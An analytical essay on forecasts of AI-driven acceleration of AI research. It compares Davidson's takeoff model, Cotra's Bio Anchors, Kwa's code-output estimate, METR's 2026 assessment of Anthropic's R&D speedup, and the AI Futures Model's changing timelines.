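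Events at Anthropic allow a rough check on his curve. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) reports that, in Davidson's central estimates, going from 1% to 20% automation takes a 100-fold increase in effective compute. It also cites Epoch AI data showing that effective compute has been growing about 12-fold a year, a pace at which a 100-fold increase takes almost two years. Yet the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months of 2026, a period in which effective compute would have grown about 3-fold at that pace.

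The comparison is loose, because AI may have been able to do much of this work before anyone handed it over, and a small gain in reliability could move many tasks past the point where people stop supervising them closely. A list of tasks with dates could help decide between these explanations by showing which kinds of work people handed to AI, whereas a mismatch with Davidson's curve would show only that the curve was too flat or too steep.

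### Capability levels and the returns to software research

Kokotajlo and Lifland find economic models such as Davidson's very informative but are wary of relying on them to predict qualitative changes in what AI can do. They prefer to forecast specific capability levels as a complement to models fitted to past data.

The two kinds of forecast can be compared through r, the returns to research effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that their own median estimates imply an r of about 4. They give Davidson's best guess in 2022 as 2, although his 2023 model uses 1.25, and his later estimate as 1.2. All of these are above 1, so progress accelerates, but at very different rates. The table assumes that r stays constant, computing power is fixed, the AI workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency and there are no other bottlenecks. It also assumes that the first doubling of efficiency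 takes a month, which was roughly the longest Davidson expected after full automation.

| Returns r | Time for a thousandfold gain in efficiency | Pace of progress by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.3 months | 3 times the initial pace |
| 2 | 3.3 months | 32 times |
| 4 | 2.5 months | 180 times |

The choice of r affects the final speed of progress more than the time the first thousandfold gain takes. In practice r should fall as software approaches its limits, so a forecast that starts at 1.2 has much less room before acceleration stops. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that in March 2025 Davidson thought it most likely that three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and possible that as many as ten would.

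The disagreement about r comes from how to count new abilities. Davidson mainly measured how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to count how much more compute an old algorithm would need to match a new AI, which could be a far larger number. They think Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, could study for billions of years and never match the best chess programs. Davidson doubles r to allow for such gains, which they consider too little. They have a good reason for going higher, but it doesn't imply a particular number. Their estimate of 4 comes from their guesses about the gaps between milestones, so it can't independently support those guesses.

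Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, builds on Davidson's model to study automation across the whole economy. In Davidson's model, more efficient software directly provides more AI labour for research, whereas in GATE the amount of software research depends on how much of the world's output people choose to invest in it. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, this makes takeoff slower, although AI arrives slightly sooner. GATE's default settings also cap software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level (about 13 doublings), compared with a trillion times (about 40 doublings) in Davidson's model.

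Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer Davidson's way of closing the loop and think GATE's limit on software is far too low. They connect Epoch AI's choices to its view that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and less from research and development. Both models divide the economy into tasks in much the same way, but their takeoff forecasts differ because of a rule about investment and a limit on software. Describing the tasks in more detail couldn't settle either of those.

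### Measurable links and two kinds of returns

Two papers from 2026 try to build such models from measurable quantities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists, divides the overall feedback from better AI to faster AI progress into separate effects. In a note for METR, two of the nine say that the effect of AI capability on the speed of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain. They describe their parameter estimates as a very loose first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence that shortages of data, experiments or computing power would end an acceleration early, so they could not rule out a long and rapid one.

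The most useful part of the paper may be its list of facts that AI companies could publish. A company can study how much its latest model speeds up its research on algorithms, but it can't observe r directly, because r depends on both that effect and how quickly research gets harder.

Tadepalli needed to know how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, but there is no comprehensive public list of those tasks. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI automates each one, but it published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore used the lengths of tasks instead of a list of named tasks.

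Tadepalli assumes that an AI with a given time horizon can do every shorter task and none that are longer. He takes 96 of METR's tasks and fits a curve to how long the longer ones took skilled people. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon removes about 60% of the work that only humans can do. If only humans could do half of all work today, that share would fall to about 3% after three doublings. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of their growth to software and the rest to computing power. He combines these figures with an elasticity of 0.61, taken from GATE, to get a capability return of 3.45.

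Task length is a poor guide to what AI can do if checkable software tasks and messy company tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. This weakens Tadepalli's result less than one might expect, because his formula uses only the growth of the time horizon, not its level. With his other inputs unchanged, the capability return would fall below 1 only if the horizon doubled more slowly than about every 15 months. The horizon for work that is hard to grade might be growing that slowly, but we can't tell from METR's 96 tasks, which are mostly software tasks with clear tests.

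Using two returns instead of one changed the forecast only modestly. The efficiency return was above 1 in 56% of Tadepalli's simulations, the capability return was above 1 in 85%, and both were above 1 in 49%. Looking only at efficiency, as most earlier work did, would have put the chance of self-sustaining acceleration 7 percentage points higher. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and he treats AI with better research taste than any human as merely more efficient at a task it can already do. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast depends heavily on both experiment compute and superhuman research taste.

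### Which part of Bio Anchors failed

Davidson's model grew out of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then forecast when increased spending and better chips and algorithms would make that training feasible. Her median forecast was around 2050. Six years later, most forecasters expect such AI considerably earlier, so people have re-examined the report to find out which part was wrong.

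Scott Alexander's answer, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), is algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200%. Her forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close. Alexander puts the growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. The gap at issue is roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years to close at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Correcting only Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress gives 13 years.

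Her figure came mainly from one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation image-recognition programs needed to match a program from 2012. The requirement halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by 68% a year. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower than on such a narrow, well-defined problem, so she lowered the rate to about 30%. Measured in doublings per year, the paper's figure was half the true rate, and her adjustment halved it again. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so she had adjusted in the wrong direction.

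Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part. A later reply on Astral Codex Ten defends her by saying that no other study of algorithmic progress existed at the time. That is nearly right, since the one alternative she knew of mostly covered problems outside machine learning, but the lack of other studies does not explain the second halving.

Davidson repeated the error. In 2023 he noted that most measurements showed software efficiency doubling every one to two years, yet he followed Cotra in assuming two and a half years, to be conservative. He estimated that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years. In 2025, writing about software progress for Forethought, he and Daniel Eth put the doubling time at about six months.

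Algorithmic progress may not be the only part that failed. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox changed two things. The new growth rates alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also guessed that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he extrapolated from that guess to cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³². That change alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and his average over several scenarios was 2030.

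For now, there is much better evidence for an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress than in the estimate of the compute requirement, because people have measured how fast algorithms improve. Nobody can measure how much compute full automation requires until someone achieves it, and Crox's lower figure depends on his 2.5% and on Davidson's untested gap. But Crox's scenario has held up well so far. He expected AI to be able to do at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, and Anthropic reached 26% in August on a stricter measure, which counts work AI actually did.

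The error was clearly easier to find because the forecast had separate components. Cotra's rate for algorithms was its own number with a stated source, so others could compare it with new data long before 2050. Early on, the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out how little evidence supported it, and two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that algorithms would improve faster. Hobbhahn also objected that Cotra had entered key rates as single values. A range for algorithmic progress would have shown how strongly the date depended on it. As it was, her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

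It is less clear that the components gave Cotra a better date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces her method back to simpler forecasts, which compared the brain's computing power with the trend in computers and had no separate term for algorithms. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used this approach in about 2000 and predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s, which now looks more accurate than Cotra's 2050. But Hans Moravec also used it, and in 1988 he predicted 2010, then in 1999 he predicted 2040.

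## Anthropic in 2026: estimating research speed from code output and from overall progress

Bio Anchors and Davidson's model forecast effects of AI that nobody could yet observe. By 2026, AI was doing enough of the research at Anthropic for outsiders to try to measure its effect, both from one part of the work and from the whole. Thomas Kwa of METR used the code that staff produced and calculated that AI had made research about 1.77 times as fast. A METR team used the rate at which Anthropic's models improved, and its figures imply that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. These estimates are of different quantities, so their closeness doesn't show that the two methods agree, and converting them to the same quantity widens the gap.

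### From lines of code to research speed

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2021 to 2024. The multiple was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. In July, Kwa worked out the labour uplift this implied. Under his demanding definition, an uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times as fast, including thinking and meetings.

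Eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa assumed that it took up half of researchers' time before AI, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, and that AI gave no help with the other half. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, the uplift is then

8^0.5 = 2.83

That formula assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1, for which there is little evidence. Normally this would be a serious weakness. If AI had made each *hour* of coding 8 times as productive, the uplift would be 2.2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.5 at an elasticity of 2. But Anthropic's 8 is the rise in *total* code output, after researchers have moved their hours to wherever they are most useful, and with that number the elasticity hardly matters:

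| Elasticity σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict bottleneck) | impossible | | |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At a low elasticity, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers spend fewer hours coding as it gets faster. Code output can then rise eightfold only if AI has made each remaining hour of coding far more productive. At a high elasticity, researchers spend more hours coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour produces the same eightfold rise. A higher elasticity therefore makes extra code more valuable but implies that AI has sped up coding less, and these two effects on the estimate of research speed nearly cancel.

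The same reasoning also limits the plausible values of the elasticity, σ. If the rest of research were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most double, because researchers would write only as much code as their other work could use. If σ were 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would now be spending 3.5% of their time on coding, which Kwa considers implausibly low. He concludes that σ is at least 0.5. Anthropic could narrow the range much further by measuring how its researchers now divide their time.

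The effects cancel this well partly by luck. They cancel best when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If it rose 20-fold, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0, so this method will become less robust if the trend continues.

Kwa then used Greenblatt's rule of thumb to convert labour uplift into research speed. Under this rule, with compute unchanged, a labour uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. In April, Anthropic had written that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa saw no contradiction, because doubling research speed under the rule takes a labour uplift of about 3.5.

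The exponent of 0.55 is a judgement. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, considered a labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put Kwa's estimate of research speed between 1.4 and 2.1.

### What the extra code is worth

Kwa's calculation treats a line of code written in 2026 as equal to one written in 2024. Not all of his colleagues at METR accepted his conclusions, and he discussed several reasons the uplift might be lower.

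AI may write more lines of code than people do for the same task. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, ten people's finished tasks contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central figure was 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. He doubted that verbosity explained more than a factor of two, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times its old level, so the later rise from 2.5 to 8 would have to come mostly from something else. This argument is good if newer models are no wordier than older ones, but Kwa had only anecdotal evidence that they aren't. He also noted that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it bloat.

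Some of the code may do something new but barely useful. For example, people at METR had used AI to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one quick check. Kwa argued that such code must have some value. Someone who chooses to spend an hour on it presumably expects at least as much value as from an hour of writing core code by hand. Few people get more than a 25-fold speedup on it, so code that would have taken an hour by hand must be worth at least 4% as much as core code that takes an hour by hand. This is a very low minimum, and it only holds if people choose well how to spend their time.

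The method infers the value of code from how much time people spend on it, which may be misleading. If researchers write more code because it has become fun, or because their managers like to see it, total output will rise more than research does. METR's 2025 trial is one reason to worry, since developers in it thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Kwa thought their inexperience with AI was partly to blame, a factor that would not apply to Anthropic's staff.

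Anthropic also counted people who build products, because it divided its total code output by everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months. A large new feature in a coding tool may win customers without making the next model arrive any sooner.

Kwa built one of these concerns into the model by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, with AI speeding up the low-stakes work far more. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in total output would mean that AI sped up low-stakes coding 23 times and high-stakes coding 2.8 times, giving a labour uplift of 2.5. The uplift stays between 2.3 and 2.7 if low-stakes code took anywhere from 30% to 90% of coding time. Correcting for verbosity as well lowers the range to 1.8–2.1.

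Kwa's central estimate for labour uplift was 2.5. He considered anything below 2 unlikely, because that would require very large effects from verbosity, useless code or badly spent time. This seems too confident. In the simple formula, an uplift of 2 corresponds to a fourfold rise in code, so the uplift would fall to 2 if the eightfold figure were overstated by a factor of two. Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, supposed that AI code was 1.5 times as verbose and that around half of it had very little value. Neither assumption is extreme, and together they would put the real increase closer to 2.5-fold and the uplift at about 1.6.

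Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code. This assumption errs in the other direction and is the best support for his conclusion. If AI also made the rest of research 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column converts research speed to overall AI progress using Greenblatt's estimate that two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. Faster research does not change the size of the training runs.

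| Assumption changed | Labour uplift | Research speed | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 to 2 | 2.75 to 2.91 | 1.74 to 1.80 | 1.50 to 1.53 |
| Coding took 30% of time before AI | 1.87 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| Coding took 70% of time before AI | 4.29 | 2.23 | 1.82 |
| Real code output up only 2.5-fold | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| AI also speeds up other work 1.3 times | 3.22 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
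| Labour exponent of 0.3 | 2.83 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Labour exponent of 0.7 | 2.83 | 2.07 | 1.71 |
| Kwa's central estimate for labour | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |

Kwa's estimate depends heavily on the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding, a figure that came from asking around. Kwa acknowledged that a more thorough analysis should vary that share. Most of the mathematics in the note concerns the elasticity, which affects the estimate least.

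### METR's estimate from the progress of the models

In November 2026, METR published an estimate that did not depend on how researchers spend their time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

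METR had unusually deep access to information from Anthropic. According to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), this included scores for internal models, data on several stages of training, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup and forecasts for a future model. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely explore the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

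Readers saw much less of the evidence than METR did, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

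Mowshowitz concludes from this that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be right, since METR called the non-public evidence more informative. But METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny. After considering its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure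 near 1.3 or 3.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the scatter of the scores around the trend, but not METR's choice of how to analyse them. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might be understated, which would make 1.9 too high, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

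METR's main estimate is a change of slope, but to some readers the arrival of Mythos Preview in the spring looks like a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) describes redrawing METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. On this graph, progress after the jump was 1.63 times as fast as before it, or 1.69 times if the new slope starts ten weeks later. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump with a smaller acceleration fitted the points quite well. The data cover too few models to rule out either version.

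METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that, it added 0.72, which gives 1.72 times the old rate. Treating the contributions as factors that multiply gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. Dividing the actual rate of 1.9 by the 1.18 that would remain without AI's contribution gives 1.61. METR's figures are not precise enough for the choice of method to matter much, so 1.7 is a fair summary.

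The uncertainty behind it does matter. With AI's share held at 80%, the ends of the 95% interval give 1.4 and 2.4, the estimate that includes all developers' models gives 1.3, and dprkay's slopes give 1.5 to 1.6. If AI's share were only half, the central figure would fall to 1.45.

Nobody outside can check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. The published quotations from staff suggest that the figure was hard to judge. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the most important factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted. METR's staff had seen far more evidence than any reader, so these comments don't refute their estimate. But they show that the estimate "from the whole" also involves a decomposition, into progress caused by AI and progress caused by everything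 else, and that METR estimated this split by judgement.

### How well the two estimates agree

Kwa's 1.77 and METR's 1.7 are close partly because they measure different things. Kwa's figure is for the speed of research, while METR's is for how fast the models improve, which also depends on larger training runs. With Greenblatt's weights, Kwa's result becomes 1.5 for overall progress, or 1.44 starting from his central labour estimate of 2.5.

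Kwa's figure also covers only April to June 2026, while METR's slope covers the year from October 2025, including months when Anthropic's staff produced much less code. Kwa's formula gives research speeds of 1.29 for the last quarter of 2025, 1.62 for the first quarter of 2026 and 1.77 for the second. Their average is 1.56, which makes overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Code output probably kept rising in the summer, which would raise the average. But research takes months to show up in a finished model, so the scores up to October should mostly reflect AI's help in the earlier quarters.

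Kwa and METR also use different baselines. Kwa compares 2026 with 2021 to 2024, when AI wrote little of the code. METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, by which time researchers were getting some help from AI. METR's figure would be somewhat above 1.7, and further from Kwa's, if its baseline were research with no AI help at all.

The estimate from code is about 1.4 or 1.5 and the estimate from the models is about 1.7, both with wide ranges. The two are compatible, but Kwa could have been wrong about labour by a large factor and still have produced an estimate inside METR's interval. Greenblatt's rule and the allowance for training runs both shrink the differences between inputs, so any labour uplift from 2 to 4 gives overall progress between 1.3 and 1.8 times as fast.

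Estimating labour uplift from overall progress leaves a lot of room for disagreement. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, Greenblatt's constants imply a labour uplift of about 3.7, which is about 50% higher than Kwa's 2.5. If AI doubles the speed of overall progress, the same constants imply an uplift of 5.3.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She wrote the Bio Anchors report and now works at METR, but did not take part in the assessment. She reasoned that if AI roughly doubles overall progress, it must make the discovery of better algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast. She then squared that figure to get a labour uplift of 4 to 9, assuming that labour and compute for experiments matter equally. She also argued that faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.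 Her final estimate was perhaps 10, and she noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

An uplift of 10 is hard to reconcile with the eightfold rise in code output that Anthropic reported. In Kwa's formula, that uplift would require a hundredfold rise if AI helped only with coding. With an eightfold rise, AI would also have to make all the other work about 12 times as fast. Part of the conflict may arise because Cotra's figure is for November and Kwa's is for the spring. The rest may arise because compute holds research back less than Cotra assumed, AI helps far more with planning and analysis than Kwa allowed, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

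Even a rough decomposition is useful here. Cotra's reasoning starts from the total and assumes nothing about which activities sped up, so by itself it doesn't imply a number of lines of code that could turn out to be implausible. Comparing it with Kwa's calculation shows which measurements could settle the question. The most useful one would measure how much AI speeds up researchers' work other than coding.

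Still, if METR's result is roughly right, Kwa's estimate from code output was closer than at least one well-informed direct guess. In April 2026 Greenblatt put the labour uplift at Anthropic at about 1.55, which by his own constants makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Greenblatt's April guess was for an earlier month, though, and the uplift was growing quickly.

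In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version, which METR saw, gave a central estimate of a speedup just below 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

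The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of progress as a warning threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Estimates of 1.7 and 2.0 are statistically indistinguishable here, but a company that acts only when the estimate reaches 2 would treat them differently.

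Kwa's calculation also has an advantage over the multipliers in AI 2027, because METR's estimate is a more independent check on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey chain and interview estimate both used a factor of 2.5, which is part of the reason both came to about 25. Kwa and METR share no such factor, since Kwa used data on code and METR used benchmark scores, and Kwa published four months earlier. But both estimates are for the same company in the same year, and Kwa works at METR, so they are less independent than results from two unconnected groups would be.

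None of this is evidence that detailed decomposition helps. Kwa divided research labour into two parts, coding and everything else, and then combined labour with compute. The estimate has some value because Anthropic had measured how much code its staff produced. A list of ten or sixty research tasks would not have improved it unless somebody had measured those tasks too. The largest remaining errors come from the time share and the value of the code, and a longer list would not reduce the uncertainty in either.

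### A steady trend at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more compute and investment in the organisation.

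The share of code that AI writes is a poor input for a calculation like Kwa's, which depends on the rise in useful code per person. If AI writes 90% of a company's code but the total has not grown, his formula gives an uplift of exactly 1. A company could have a high share and a small rise if its staff spend the time they save on checking. By Google DeepMind's own account, a forecaster who inferred a large speedup there from "AI writes most of the code" would have been wrong.

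Anthropic may rely more on AI than Google DeepMind does, or Google DeepMind may have more work that AI can't yet do. But the finding of no significant acceleration is also consistent with a moderate one. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a speedup of 1.2 could easily go undetected in an index with similar noise.

AI can be speeding up research even when the trend is steady. Suppose new ideas are getting harder to find, and progress without AI would have slowed to 80% of its old rate. AI that made progress 1.25 times as fast would then keep the index on a straight line. METR and Google DeepMind compared current progress with past progress, whereas Kwa, and Anthropic in its August report, tried to compare it with what progress would have been without AI. The two comparisons give different answers whenever progress would have sped up or slowed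 down for reasons other than AI.

This may partly explain a later remark by Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). AI can be a major factor in progress that has not sped up, and it can help a company release models more often without changing the slope of its index. Something may also have changed after October, or Kavukcuoglu's wording may have been less precise than the safety report's. He gave no number, so the remark isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If Google DeepMind published how much its code output per person has risen and how its researchers now spend their time, the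 same rough calculation could at least be done for a second company.

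## The AI Futures Model and its forecasts of 2026

METR's report on Anthropic gave forecasters a rare chance to check a takeoff model against a measurement. In December 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project had released the *AI Futures Model*, a simulation that replaced the calculations behind AI 2027. In November 2026, they inferred from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large.

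### How the model works

The model tracks two skills, coding and research taste, through a loop:

1. People and AI write code, and together with the compute available for experiments, this determines how many experiments a company can run.
2. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
3. What it learns makes its software more efficient, with diminishing returns as ideas get harder to find.
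4. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, the measure that Davidson used.
5. With more effective compute, AI can do more of the coding and has better research taste, and the loop repeats.

The first milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is slightly weaker than AI 2027's superhuman coder. The original model estimated when an automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon as effective compute grows, until it reached a guess at the horizon such an AI would need. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which adds the research taste of the best human.

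Once AI does all the coding, more coding helps less and less, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. A fast takeoff then usually requires research taste to improve quickly enough to sustain the acceleration by itself. This can be measured by how long each doubling of AI's research speedup takes, as a ratio to the one before. In AI 2027 this ratio was about 0.7. In the new model, with Lifland's inputs, the median is 1.2, though the doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months at a ratio of 0.7 and 13 years at 1.2. Growth in compute and improvements in coding make the model's takeoffs faster than this.

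### More mechanisms and fewer skills

The new model describes the research process in more detail than AI 2027 did. It has separate inputs for experiment compute, compute growth and growth of the human workforce. The simulation now calculates the speedup at each milestone, which Kokotajlo and Lifland had set at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000.

The AI Futures Model describes the skills in less detail than the earlier forecast did. It drops the list of gaps between a benchmark and a real company's work, which had separate estimates for feedback loops, large codebases and parallel projects. It treats everything in research other than coding as either research taste or compute.

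Even with its extra mechanisms, the model still depends on the hardest guess, which is how fast research would go if coding labour were unlimited. The 90% interval for this input runs from 2 to 201 times the normal pace. Nearly the same question accounted for most of the gap between 417 and 26 in AI 2027's estimates for the superhuman AI researcher.

With every input at Lifland's median, the date of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The authors broke the five years down roughly as follows:

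| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates for inputs, mostly the growth of the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments as a separate input | 1 year |

(If the old model's time horizon grows exponentially instead of accelerating, it gives September 2028, and the delay is just over three years.)

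The largest change came from correcting two flaws in the old model. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so AI that doubled the pace of software research would have doubled the pace of progress forever. It also overestimated how much AI would help in the years before the superhuman coder, and the interpolation bug explained about half of that overestimate. Most of the delay therefore came from better modelling, and less from new evidence about AI.

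Lifland and Kokotajlo then each used their judgement to move the results later. Lifland changed his median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and data shortages. Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030, although he still felt that events would follow AI 2027 with a delay of only a year or two.

### Earlier dates in April and new anchors in August

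Both medians then moved earlier:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change in April mainly to METR's revised task suite, results for new AI models, and shorter estimates of the time horizon's doubling time. The structure of the forecasting model had little to do with it. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both put the median doubling time at 5.5 months, and they lowered it to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, that change alone brings the automated coder forward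 by about six months.

Nobody knows what time horizon full coding automation requires, so an impression of one AI model could move the forecast date by half a year. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this uncertainty a huge weakness of the method and doubt that any finite horizon would necessarily be enough. They also criticize the method over the long-running dispute about whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially.

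In August they added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One uses revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a leading company would have when it fully automated coding, then extends the trend.

The other, which they prefer, uses *coding uplift*, meaning how many times more coding gets done with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the rest grows exponentially. Their simplest version has three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

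| Input changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today of 1.2, near the top of METR's trial results | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 4, the average in Anthropic's April staff survey | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 required, as in the full model | September 2028 |

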